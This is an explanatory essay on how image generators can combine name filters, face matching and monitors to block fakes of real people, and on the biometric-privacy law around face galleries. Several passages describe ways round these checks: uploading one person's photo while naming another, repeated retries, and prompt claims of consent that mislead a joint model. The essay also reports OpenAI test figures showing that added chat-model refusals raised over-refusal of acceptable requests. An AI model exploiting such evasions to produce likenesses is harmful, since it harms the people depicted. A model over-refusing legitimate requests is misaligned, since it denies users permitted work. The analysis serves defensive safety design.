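Cui and colleagues counted 2,700 celebrities in the board's material, and the 50 most frequent accounted for 38.35 per cent of the celebrity material. A face-matching gallery of those 50 people would cover about 17 per cent of everything on the board. Including all 2,700 would raise the coverage to 44 per cent, and covering more would require storing the faces of private people.

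The figures describe what people on one 4chan board wanted, and another site could have a very different mix. Earlier studies found that only 4.7 per cent of targets were not celebrities, but one of the main sites they examined, MrDeepFakes, accepted only celebrities as targets. Some creators on the 4chan board refused requests for celebrities. Most of the material came from openly available models such as Stable Diffusion and Wan, a video generator. Users can run these on their own computers without any filter, so better checks at OpenAI or Google would not have stopped it.

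For a company that controls its generator, the study strengthens the case for a rule against sexualising any uploaded photograph, whoever it shows. The company could also use face comparison without a gallery, by checking each face in the finished picture against the faces in the photograph the user uploaded. Cui and colleagues used face recognition in a similar way to find out which requests had been answered, looking for the person in the request photograph among the fakes posted in the same thread. They found a match or a named target for 22.60 per cent of requests, and they think the true figure is higher because the method is less reliable on unclear faces.

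In a generator, this comparison would distinguish a user who wants to depict the person in an uploaded photograph from one who only wants to copy its lighting or pose. The service could then apply stricter rules to the first kind of request, even without identifying the person. The comparison still wouldn't show whether that person was the user or had agreed to be depicted.

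## How the two verdicts are combined

The name filter and the face check can disagree. The name filter may flag a prompt about a grandmother called Maria Keller, while the face check finds no match for the woman in the picture. If a user uploads a politician's photograph and asks for "this man" in handcuffs, the name filter may find nothing while the face check finds a match. The operator has to decide in advance what happens in each case.

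### Blocking on either flag or on both

Under the either-flag rule, the system blocks when the name filter or the face matcher raises a flag, so a forbidden picture reaches the user only if both checks miss it. If the system instead blocks only when both raise a flag, a miss by either check lets the picture through.

Call the two checks' miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and their false-block rates *f*₁ and *f*₂. If the checks make their errors independently, the combined rates are:

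| Rule | Share of forbidden pictures missed | Share of permitted pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either flag | *m*₁ × *m*₂ | 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) |
| Both flags | 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) | *f*₁ × *f*₂ |

Daugman, a Cambridge computer scientist who developed algorithms for iris recognition, derives the same formulas in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* for pairs of identity tests, such as a voice test and a fingerprint test.

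Suppose the name filter misses 30 per cent of forbidden pictures and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of permitted ones, while the face check misses 15 per cent and wrongly blocks 1 per cent. The either-flag rule then misses 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5 per cent and wrongly blocks 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 2.98 per cent. Requiring both flags misses 1 − 0.70 × 0.85 = 40.5 per cent and wrongly blocks 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02 per cent. For a million requests, 5,000 of them for forbidden pictures, the results are:

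| Rule | Forbidden pictures shown | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Name filter alone | 1,500 | 19,900 |
| Face check alone | 750 | 9,950 |
| Either flag | 225 | 29,651 |
| Both flags | 2,025 | 199 |

Daugman warns that adding a weaker test to a stronger one can make the overall result worse. In his example, the stronger test makes 200 errors in 200,000 trials, but combining it with a test that is wrong ten times as often produces 1,100 errors, whichever rule combines them. Similarly, in the table above, the face check alone makes 10,700 errors, and adding the name filter under the either-flag rule raises the total to 29,876.

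A total like this gives a refused birthday picture the same weight as a fake photograph of a bribe, and few operators would agree that the two are equally bad. But the operator should still know the ratio of added false blocks to additional forbidden pictures stopped. Here the name filter stops another 525 forbidden pictures and adds 19,701 false blocks, or about 38 to 1.

Daugman's remedy is to adjust the weaker test before combining it with the stronger one. An operator could restrict the name filter to exact matches with distinctive names. If that cut the filter's false-block rate to 0.1 per cent and raised its miss rate to 40 per cent, the either-flag rule would let through 300 forbidden pictures instead of 225, but false blocks would fall from 29,651 to about 10,900.

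Assuming independence makes little difference to the either-flag rule's false blocks, which must lie between 2 and 3 per cent however much the checks' errors overlap. It matters more for the rule's misses, which could be anywhere from zero to 15 per cent. Suppose 10 per cent of forbidden pictures show people who are in neither the blocklist nor the gallery, and the checks' other misses are independent. If the overall miss rates are still 30 and 15 per cent, the two checks together miss 11.1 per cent of forbidden pictures, compared with 4.5 per cent if all their misses were independent. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test with little or no excess of shared misses, but the image check in that test was a general monitor, which doesn't use a gallery and so can't miss people because they are absent from one.

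### Checking the face only if the prompt passes

Under the either-flag rule, an operator can run the face check only on requests that pass the name filter. This takes less computation than running both checks every time and blocks the same requests, because the service blocks any prompt the name filter flags, whatever the face check finds. OpenAI describes this order for ChatGPT Images 2.5, but with a general monitor and no documented face matching.

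In the worked example, the name filter stops 23,400 of the million requests, so the service avoids only 2.3 per cent of the face checks. It probably saves more by not generating those 23,400 pictures.

The drawback is that the operator doesn't learn what result the face check would have given for the blocked requests. If the name filter wrongly refuses thousands of prompts about people called Maria Keller, the logs contain no pictures that would show the mistake. The operator can check by generating pictures from a sample of refused prompts without showing them to anyone, much as OpenAI did when it tested Images 2.0.

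### Why requiring both flags defeats the purpose

A service whose users complain about false blocks may prefer to block an image only when both the name filter and the face matcher flag it. A prompt about a neighbour called John Smith would then go through unless the face in the picture also matched a famous John Smith.

But under this rule face matching can only release requests that the name filter would have blocked, so it can't stop any that the filter lets through. Suppose a user uploads a press photograph of Marta Keller, the invented minister, and asks for "this woman" accepting an envelope of cash. The face check may match her with near certainty, but the service still shows the picture because the prompt contained no name. It also shows the picture when the name filter fails to recognise a description of her, or when her likeness appears without anyone requesting it.

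Likenesses of people the prompt doesn't name were the main reason for adding a second check. The rule misses 40.5 per cent of forbidden pictures on average, but it misses all of those whose prompts the name filter doesn't flag. Even with a perfect face check, the service would still miss 30 per cent of forbidden pictures.

Requiring both flags makes more sense if the rule applies only to ambiguous names. A service could block prompts with distinctive names immediately, wait for a face match when the name is a common one like John Smith, and block images with a strong face match whether or not the prompt contains a name.

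### Letting the prompt change the match threshold

A yes-or-no verdict discards useful information, because it treats a face that scores just below the match threshold the same as one that resembles nobody in the gallery. Daugman mentions that a system can combine similarity scores before applying any decision rule. A simple version for an image generator would lower the match threshold for any person the prompt appears to mention.

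To see why this helps, suppose a generated face gets a borderline score when compared with Marta Keller's, and such a score is 50 times as common among pictures of her as among pictures of other people. If she appears in one in 10,000 pictures whose prompts don't mention her, the odds that this one shows her are 1 to 9,999 before the comparison and 50 to 9,999 after it, a probability of about 0.5 per cent. If the prompt names her, and seven in ten such prompts produce her likeness, the odds are 7 to 3 before the comparison and 350 to 3 after it, so the same face and score give a probability of about 99 per cent.

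OpenAI documented a similar arrangement for Sora in 2024, though it covered children rather than named people. A classifier predicted whether the prompt referred to someone under 18. If so, OpenAI applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content, including in the finished video. OpenAI didn't describe any adjustment for a public figure's name.

An operator should be more willing to let the prompt increase suspicion than reduce it. Someone who types the minister's name probably means her or a namesake. But a user who calls the woman "my neighbour" may be lying, and if those words raised the threshold, dishonest users would soon learn to include them. If an operator lowers the threshold for named people and raises it for everyone else to limit false blocks, the check becomes weaker for uploaded photographs and descriptions, where it is most needed.

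### Comparing the face with the person named

The service could use *name-guided comparison*, in which it compares the generated face only with the person named in the prompt and searches the full gallery only when it finds no name. If several famous people are called John Smith, the service would compare the face with each of them.

The advantage comes from making fewer comparisons. To keep false alarms at about 1 per cent, a search of 10,000 people needs a false match rate of about one in a million per comparison, while a comparison with one person can tolerate one in 100. The operator can therefore use a much lower match threshold for a single person and catch weaker likenesses, such as a minister in profile or wearing sunglasses.

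The name filter has to identify the person without blocking the request, since a refused prompt produces no face to compare. Name-guided comparison therefore suits services that allow some depictions of real people, or that don't want to refuse a common name just because a public figure shares it. A service that bans every public figure may prefer to refuse distinctive names immediately.

If the service compares a face only with the person named in the prompt, a user could evade the check by naming one person and uploading a photograph of another. An honest user could cause the same problem by requesting a picture of several people and naming only one. The remedy is to search the full gallery at the normal threshold every time, and also to compare the face with the named person at a lower threshold.

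Suppose the lower threshold reduces the face check's misses from 15 to 5 per cent when the name filter has identified the person, as it does for 70 per cent of forbidden pictures. The combined system then misses 0.70 × 5 + 0.30 × 15 = 8 per cent of forbidden pictures. If the extra comparison has a false match rate of 1 per cent, the system wrongly blocks about 1.02 per cent of permitted pictures, barely more than the face check alone. It misses more than the either-flag rule (8 per cent against 4.5) but causes about a third as many false blocks. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and an operator would have to measure the real rate.

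Neither OpenAI nor Google documents name-guided comparison in its published descriptions of these generators and their checks on real people, though either company may use it internally.

### One model for the prompt, the upload and the picture

A service can also give all the evidence to one model and have it return a single verdict. OpenAI did this for some of Sora's filters in 2024. It customised a GPT model to look for a few kinds of material, including deceptive content. OpenAI wanted to detect combinations that broke the rules even when no single part did. Because a video took several seconds to generate, OpenAI could run some of these checks during that time without making the user wait longer.

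A joint model can use clues that are too weak to trigger either check alone. The prompt might mention "the minister from the bridge opening", and the finished face might only roughly resemble Marta Keller. Each check would let this through, but a model given both clues might classify the picture as an intended depiction of her. It could also take into account that the user asked for a cartoon.

The disadvantage of using one model for both checks is that text in the prompt can mislead the whole system. If a user claims that the woman in the picture is an actress who has agreed to take part, the model may allow the image. A face matcher that receives only the picture isn't affected by such claims. Separate checks also make errors easier to trace, because the operator can measure each one's misses and false blocks.

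An operator could keep the face matcher and give its score to the joint model as an additional input. The matcher would identify the person, which a general monitor may be unable to do, and the model would assess the scene. The operator could also block any picture with a very high match score, whatever the model's output, so that a cleverly worded prompt can't override a near-certain match.

OpenAI leaves much of its own arrangement undisclosed. It didn't explain whether Sora's joint filter could recognise particular people, and it doesn't specify whether the Images 2.5 monitor still has access to the prompt when it checks the finished picture.

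### What Google's celebrity codes reveal

Google publishes more detail than OpenAI about which check stopped a request. Its documentation for Imagen on Vertex AI, a developer platform, lists code 29310472 for a celebrity in the prompt and 15236754 for a celebrity in the image. Google lists the same codes for Gemini image generation. Google's description implies that a request is blocked if either the prompt or the image is flagged.

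The codes can still be confusing. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, the developer who asked for John Smith received the prompt code, but the error message said Google had filtered out all the images, as if it had already generated them. Google may have done so before acting on the prompt, or it may use the same message for blocked prompts and blocked images.

Another code, 64151117, covers "Celebrity or child" and applies to both prompts and images. A developer who receives it can't tell whether the prompt or the image triggered it, or whether it was for a suspected celebrity or a suspected child. Google's Veo documentation defines the same code more vaguely, as a general safety violation.

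Developers can ask Imagen to return scores for categories such as violence and politics, but Google's example includes no celebrity score, and the company withholds the scores of some sensitive filters. Developers therefore can't tell whether the name John Smith scored just above a threshold or matched a list entry. Google also doesn't disclose how often its celebrity checks are wrong, or whether a name in the prompt changes how it judges the image.

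### The price of another gate

Each check added under an either-flag rule can stop more forbidden pictures, but it can also refuse more permitted requests. OpenAI measured this trade-off in its March 2025 addendum for ChatGPT's image generator. The system already blocked some prompts and some finished pictures, and OpenAI tested the effect of also letting the chat model refuse a request before calling the generator.

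OpenAI reported two scores for each test. One measured how well the system avoided unsafe output, and the other measured how well it avoided refusing acceptable requests. A perfect score on either is 1.

| Test | Safety score, without and with chat refusals | Score for avoiding over-refusal, without and with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations written by outside testers | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
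| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Prompts reflecting real-world use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

On the synthetic conversations, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent, about a fifth, but raised over-refusals from 10.1 to 17.0 per cent. If the over-refusal rate covers only acceptable requests, the chat model refused about 8 per cent of the acceptable requests that the other checks would have allowed. On the testers' conversations, its refusals prevented more than a third of the remaining unsafe results but more than doubled over-refusals.

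Over-refusals rose much less on the prompts meant to reflect real use, from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. The other two tests were designed to probe the limits of the policy, so they probably contained many more acceptable requests that looked suspicious. Unsafe results also fell only slightly, from 7.1 to 6.8 per cent.

These scores cover all of OpenAI's policy areas, including violence and sexual content, so they don't show what a face check would add. A chat model may also refuse many of the same requests that a prompt filter blocks, since both respond largely to the user's words. A face check examines the output image, so it might catch more of what the prompt filter misses than a chat model would. The results are still a good reason to measure false blocks for the whole system, because checks that each wrongly block only a few requests can together block enough to irritate users.

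### Rewriting the prompt or drawing again

The service can edit a flagged prompt instead of refusing it. If the name filter finds "Marta Keller", the service can replace her name with "a politician", generate the picture, and use the face check to make sure the rest of the description hasn't still produced her face.

Rewriting also makes some mistakes less serious. If the filter wrongly flags the grandmother called Maria Keller and replaces her name with "an elderly woman", the picture may hardly change, because the generator couldn't have produced her likeness from her name anyway.

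When the face check flags a picture that nobody meant to be a likeness, the service can generate another. If 1 per cent of innocent pictures match somebody by chance, and each attempt is independent, one innocent request in 10,000 will fail twice. But some prompts will fail repeatedly, because their descriptions keep producing a face that resembles the same real person.

Redrawing a blocked picture is riskier when the user wants the likeness. If every attempt produces a good likeness and the face check misses 15 per cent of them independently, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. The operator should therefore limit automatic retries and avoid them when the prompt or an upload points to the person the face check found. Users can also retry by hand, so a determined user may still get a likeness through even if the check misses few pictures.

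### Sending disagreements to a person

An operator could block a picture when both checks flag it, release it when neither does, and send the rest to a human reviewer. In the worked example, if the service generated every picture, exactly one check would flag 1,800 forbidden pictures and 29,452 permitted ones. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 260 hours per million requests, and about 94 per cent of the reviewed pictures would be permitted ones.

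Few services could have people review every disagreement between the two checks while users wait. A smaller queue might contain only disagreements about people for whom a fake would be especially damaging, such as election candidates. In 2024, OpenAI also had human reviewers watch for patterns of misuse on Sora. It promised to notify users who broke its rules and let them respond. Reviewing patterns can help the operator deal with someone who keeps making fakes of the same minister, but the operator can't recall a picture the user has already saved.

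### Replacing the face

A service can also edit the finished picture so that it no longer shows the real person. *REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this without changing the generator. The system first gives the picture and a written policy to a model that can interpret images (Gemini 3.5 Flash in the main version). The model returns a label such as "public figure", a description of the picture, a harmless replacement, the words that identify what to change, and a box around the person. For a picture of Donald Trump, the replacement might be "politician".

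An existing image editor then finds the parts of the picture that match those words and redraws them. On its own, this editor sometimes changed the wrong person. For example, when it replaced Brad Pitt, it also altered the man beside him. ReVision allows an edit only where the editor's selected area overlaps the box, so the other man's face stays the same if he is outside the box.

Singh and colleagues used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to test whether the faces were still recognisable. Before editing, its average confidence was 0.87 for Brad Pitt, 0.90 for Joe Biden, 0.93 for Donald Trump and 1.00 for Elon Musk. After editing, it was 0.00 for all four. The detector sometimes returned another celebrity's name, but with a confidence of no more than 0.26.

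The researchers also asked 35 undergraduates to judge 36 pictures, half of them edited. The students recognised the forbidden subject in about 96 per cent of judgements on the original pictures and 15.4 per cent on the edited ones. The rate for edited pictures fell to 10.2 per cent when the researchers excluded generic answers such as "superhero". The pictures also included copyrighted characters, nudity, weapons, and drugs or alcohol, and the researchers did not report a separate result for real people.

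Replacing a face is useful only if the system detects it. Gemini flagged 82.9 per cent of the pictures meant to contain public figures, compared with 61.5 per cent for GPT-4o and 60.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model. GPT-4o declined to answer for 40 of these pictures, which counted as misses. The percentages only approximate recall, because nobody checked whether each picture showed the intended person. The benchmark also used only five public figures, and the four named in the detector test are among the most famous men in the world. Matching against a gallery of reference faces might work better for a lesser-known minister. ReVision's editor could use a bounding box from a face detector as easily as one from Gemini.

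Editing also takes time. Gemini took a median of 7.2 seconds to analyse a picture, and each replacement added one or two seconds. Qwen took only 1.6 seconds on the researchers' hardware.

Replacing the face may serve the user better than refusing the request. A novelist whose heroine accidentally resembles an actress keeps the rest of the illustration, but may not want a different heroine, particularly if earlier pages of the book show the old one. A new face may also fail to protect the minister if her name is still on a banner in the picture. The service should therefore run both checks again on the edited picture, including any writing in it, before showing it to the user.

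## Biometric data and the law

Output face matching requires data about people's faces, and in the European Union and some US states, a company may need each person's consent before creating that data. The name filter's blocklist is also personal data under European law, but it isn't *biometric data*, the legal category for bodily measurements that can identify someone.

### The data behind one picture

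Suppose a user uploads a party photograph of Marta Keller, the invented minister, with her cousin, and asks for a picture of the two of them at a roulette table. The service computes an embedding for each face in the finished picture and compares it with a gallery that includes the minister. If the service also compares the generated faces with the uploaded ones, it needs embeddings of the uploaded faces too. It may then log that this user's picture matched the minister.

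| Data | Whose data it may be | How long the service needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery embedding | The minister | As long as the service protects her likeness |
| Embedding of an uploaded face | The minister or her cousin | Until the comparison ends |
| Embedding of a generated face | The person it resembles, or nobody | Until the comparison ends |
| Log entry | The user and the minister | Until any appeal or misuse investigation ends |

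The cousin has the least say in this. She isn't a public figure, didn't upload the photograph and may never have heard of the service.

The log can reveal a lot about the user. Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives special protection to biometric data and to data that reveal someone's political opinions or concern their sex life. A record of ten blocked pictures mocking the minister probably shows what the user thinks of her party.

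The gallery of face embeddings is small and easy to steal. If each embedding has 512 numbers of four bytes, 10,000 people take up about 20 megabytes. Thieves with the same recognition model could compare an embedding with any photograph, without having to turn it back into a face. A stolen gallery of politicians is of limited use, since anyone can build one from press pictures. The theft would be more serious if the gallery contained private people who had registered their faces.

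### When a photograph becomes biometric data

PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, divides the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) of the GDPR into four criteria. The data must be personal data, result from "specific technical processing", relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification.

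A photograph doesn't usually meet all four conditions. Under Recital 51 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016), photographs count as biometric data only when a company processes them by technical means that allow it to identify or authenticate a person. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2018), published the example of the country's Public Services Card, where printing a simple JPEG portrait does not amount to biometric processing. Kindt (2023), in *Regulating Biometrics*, notes that the requirement for technical processing effectively excludes raw images in a database or on a social network.

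An operator's folder of press photographs is therefore ordinary personal data. The gallery embeddings it computes from them fairly clearly meet all four criteria, because the operator creates them to recognise particular people.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. A company can often process ordinary personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. Recital 47 gives fraud prevention as an example, so a company trying to stop fake photographs could make a reasonable case. But legitimate interest isn't among the exceptions in Article 9, so it isn't enough to justify a face gallery.

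### Enrolling public figures without asking them

Explicit consent is the safest exception, but an operator would have to obtain it from everybody in the gallery, including politicians who dislike the company. The exception for data "manifestly made public by the data subject", which supporters of a public-figure gallery might prefer, is a doubtful fit. A senator who posts her portrait hasn't published an embedding of it, and photographs of her in a newspaper were published by the newspaper rather than by her.

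Another exception allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but a company can rely on it only if EU or national law provides a basis. A parliament could, for example, pass a law authorising face matching to protect candidates during an election. The GDPR doesn't cover dead people, although member states may make their own rules for them, so a company could enrol the face of a dead public figure, such as Princess Diana, more easily than that of almost any living politician.

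Even with a valid exception, the operator would normally have to tell people that it holds their data. Under Recital 62, this duty does not apply when informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the number of people is one consideration. That argument would be weak for a list of celebrities, because most of them can be reached through agents or press offices.

The EU's AI Act also limits how an operator can collect the photographs. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from public sources or surveillance footage, according to Harneys' *The EU AI Act* (2025). Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) reports that the European Commission's guidance describes tools that extract faces "indiscriminately" to build databases of billions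 of images. The guidance isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

Searching for photographs of 1,000 named ministers appears to count as targeted collection, whereas downloading every face on news sites and working out the names later does not. Verma and colleagues' method of searching for each person by name looks targeted, though an operator copying it should discard any other people's faces that turn up in the results. Targeted collection is still not an exception to Article 9.

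### Consent and damages in Illinois and Texas

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, requires a private company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric identifiers, for what purpose, and for how long. The company must then get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The Act makes no exception for famous people. It covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not photographs. The legislature reasoned that people cannot change their biometric identifiers if they are stolen, as they can a social security number.

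The company also has to publish a policy for destroying the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The three-year limit makes little sense for a senator whose face is in the matching gallery but who has never interacted with the company.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if higher. Since August 2024, a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method.

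If 300 people in a gallery could sue under Illinois law, they could recover $1,000 each at the rate for negligent violations, or $300,000 in total, plus legal costs. A large AI company could easily afford that. But if the service also computes temporary embeddings of uploaded faces, and those uploads include a million people with valid Illinois claims, they could recover $1 billion at the same rate. The embeddings may therefore carry more legal risk than the gallery, if courts treat them as biometric identifiers.

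According to Orrick's *Rivera v. Google Bolsters Article III Challenges to Privacy Suits* (2019), BIPA is generally regarded as the strictest of three state biometric laws, the others being those of Texas and Washington. Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act also requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures a record of their face geometry for a commercial purpose. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so an actor whose face is in a gallery can't sue under it.

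### Embeddings in court

In *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (2017), heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Lindabeth Rivera alleged that a Google Photos user had taken about eleven photographs of her and that Google had automatically scanned them to create a template of her face. Rivera didn't have a Google Photos account herself. Google argued that BIPA excludes photographs and therefore anything derived from them, so only a scan of someone physically present would count.

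Judge Edmond Chang disagreed, reading "biometric identifier" to mean a set of measurements used to identify a person, however they are taken, just as a fingerprint may be taken in ink or as a digital image. He also noted that BIPA's second category, "biometric information", stops companies from evading the law by converting an identifier into something else, such as a mathematical representation. A face embedding can fairly be described as a representation of this kind.

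The case was at an early stage, so Chang had to assume that the allegations were true. He later refused to authorise an immediate appeal, writing that there was "literally no precedent on Google's side", according to Biometric Update's *Google denied immediate appeal to ruling in face recognition suit*. Perkins Coie's *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds* reports that Google won in December 2018 because the court found that the plaintiffs had not suffered the kind of concrete injury that federal courts require. The outcome did not depend on whether a face template is a biometric identifier. In *Google Photos Defeats Privacy Lawsuit Over Face Scans*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a California court had reached an apparently conflicting decision on injury in a similar case against Facebook.

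The facts in the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) are closer to output face matching. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature computed an embedding of each face (Facebook's term was "face signature") and compared it with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition. Facebook deleted the signature immediately, whether or not there was a match.

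The appeal court held that BIPA protects people who have no relationship with a company, even if getting their consent is impractical. That would worry the operator of an image generator, whose users can upload photographs of anyone. But the court also held that a scan counts as a biometric identifier only if it can identify a person, and it found no evidence that Facebook's signatures could identify non-users. Zellmer had shown that a signature could predict age and gender, but these are not enough to identify one person, and Facebook's system had matched him to a woman.

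The court relied partly on a Facebook manager's statement that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature to learn about the person. This is a weak reason, because face matching doesn't involve reversing embeddings. A better explanation is that Facebook had no template of Zellmer to compare his signature with. On that reading, the minister's cousin is in Zellmer's position, but the minister isn't, because the gallery contains her face and the operator put it there to recognise her. In *Patel v. Facebook*, an earlier case, the same court treated creating face templates without consent as the central harm that BIPA addresses.

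The Ninth Circuit also left open whether creating an embedding and deleting it almost immediately counts as "collecting" it. The decision's influence is uncertain because, as Goldman (2024) notes in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, this federal court isn't the leading authority on an Illinois law. He expects far fewer BIPA lawsuits if other courts follow the decision, but if they don't, the Illinois Supreme Court may have to settle the matter.

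### Faces that a computer drew

Rivera and Zellmer both complained about photographs of themselves. A generated face is a harder case because its measurements may not come from a real person.

If the generator invents a face that resembles nobody, the embedding is probably nobody's personal data. If a user edits a press photograph of a minister and her face hardly changes, the embedding still contains her measurements. The law is less clear when the generator produces a likeness from her name. That embedding describes the generated face, which only approximates hers, but the service computes it to check whether the picture shows her, and a match singles her out. A regulator could reasonably treat it as her biometric data under the GDPR's definition, though an operator would have reasonable grounds to object. BIPA's wording is also unclear on this point.

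Whether a person in an image is identifiable may depend largely on what else the service holds. Under the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), a draft amendment, the test would take into account all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify that person. A company with a minister's face embedding in its gallery already has such a means, while one that only stores the minister's picture may not. However, a human viewer can recognise a famous face without a gallery.

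A mistaken match can also create a false record about a real person. For example, if an invented character's face matches an actress's by chance, the service may log the match under the actress's name. The GDPR gives her the right to have that record corrected, but she is unlikely to find out that it exists.

### Recognition without a gallery

Helbing's legal commentary *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* considers the aim of the processing decisive. Data are personal but not biometric if the processing doesn't aim at unique identification or lacks the required technical step. A general image monitor may recognise the minister without a stored embedding of her face, but that alone may not exempt it from biometric law.

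If the operator asks the monitor only whether a picture shows somebody taking a bribe, Article 9's rule on biometric data probably doesn't apply, even if the model could have named the person shown. If the operator also asks whether the person is a real politician, and which one, identification becomes part of the purpose. The operator could still argue that the model examines the whole picture and never measures the face separately. A regulator could answer that the person is just as identifiable whether the identifying information is stored in a gallery or spread through the model's parameters.

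The regulator's argument seems stronger under the GDPR, whose definition of biometric data depends on identification, and the operator's in Illinois, where the statute requires a scan of face geometry. A company that chooses a monitor mainly for legal reasons should therefore carefully check the instructions it gives the monitor.

Comparing an uploaded face with the face in the generated image raises a similar doubt. The comparison shows whether both pictures are of the same person, but not who that person is. This looks safer than searching a gallery, but recital 51 mentions authentication as well as identification, and face authentication also works by checking whether two faces match.

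### Objecting by face

An operator that uses face matching to enforce an actor's objection has to keep an embedding of his face for as long as the objection stands. If the operator erases his biometric data at his request, it can no longer recognise him.

The actor can resolve this by consenting to let the operator use his face only to block pictures, and the objection form could include the written release that Illinois requires. But an actor who objects because he doesn't trust the company with his face has to give it a good photograph. The resulting list is also sensitive, because it may include people whose former partners have made fakes of them.

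An operator can't easily avoid the problem by preparing a gallery of everyone in advance. Under recital 64 of the GDPR, companies shouldn't keep personal data solely to respond to potential requests. Under recital 57, a company that can't identify someone from the data it holds needn't acquire more just to comply with the regulation, but it shouldn't refuse extra information that people offer in support of their rights. These passages concern data protection requests in general, so applying them to likeness blocking is an inference, though they fit a system in which the actor chooses whether to supply his face.

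If he refuses, the operator can put his name on the blocklist and use a monitor to detect harmful pictures. These measures can miss harmless-looking pictures made from an uploaded photograph, which may be what he objects to.

### Duties to prevent fake intimate images

Privacy law makes face galleries difficult to build, but newer laws put pressure on companies to stop their generators from producing sexual fakes. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The European Union's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the article.

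A company can break the ban even if it never intended its generator for this purpose. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the ban also covers providers when such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Recital 12 in the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), limits this to systems without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must reflect the state of the art and take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them.

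The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, training models to refuse, prompt guardrails, output controls and content filters. Face matching isn't among them, although an operator could use it as an output control. A service that blocks all realistic sexual pictures can comply without a gallery. A service that allows sexual pictures of invented adults must distinguish those adults from real people. Face matching could help, but neither a gallery of celebrities nor a comparison with the user's uploads would cover everyone.

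Under the recital, systems intended to make intimate pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, and enrolment is an obvious one. A depiction can count as realistic even if it doesn't fully match the person's actual appearance, but the ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. It also doesn't cover a fake photograph of the minister taking a bribe, unless the image is sexual.

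The ban may not give a company a legal basis for a face gallery. Recital 9 of the same amending law describes an express legal basis for processing special categories of data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. The recitals on intimate images describe no equivalent for recognising faces, and recital 12 requires companies that track misuse to comply fully with privacy law. An operator might be able to use the bias provision to test whether its face matcher wrongly flags some demographic groups more than others, but that is a narrower use than running the gallery.

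The penalties are large enough to influence a company's choices. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so its view of what counts as an adequate safeguard may still change. If most large services adopted face matching, a regulator might regard it as state of the art.

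The US Take It Down Act of 2025 applies after an image has been made. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Platforms can find identical copies by comparing image files, so the law doesn't require face matching.

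### Holding less face data

An operator that still wants face matching can keep less data. The simplest step is to delete the embeddings of uploaded and generated faces as soon as the comparison ends, as Facebook did with its face signatures. Deleting them doesn't affect accuracy, but the operator can no longer examine an embedding to find out why the system missed a match. It can measure errors on a separate set of test pictures instead. The legal benefit is less certain, since the GDPR applies even to data that a company processes only for a moment.

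An operator can also disguise the gallery with a secret transformation that preserves the similarity scores. The shortened embeddings used earlier were (0.6, 0.8, 0) for a generated face and (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the minister, with a similarity of 0.96. If the secret rule swaps the first and third numbers and reverses the sign of the second, the embeddings become (0, −0.8, 0.6) and (0, −0.6, 0.8), and their similarity is still 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real systems would use a more complicated rule, but any rotation or reflection preserves cosine similarity, apart from tiny rounding errors.

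Someone who steals only the transformed gallery can't directly compare it with embeddings of ordinary photographs. After a theft, the operator can transform the gallery again with a new rule. The protection fails if the thief also gets the rule, or enough matching pairs of original and transformed embeddings to work it out.

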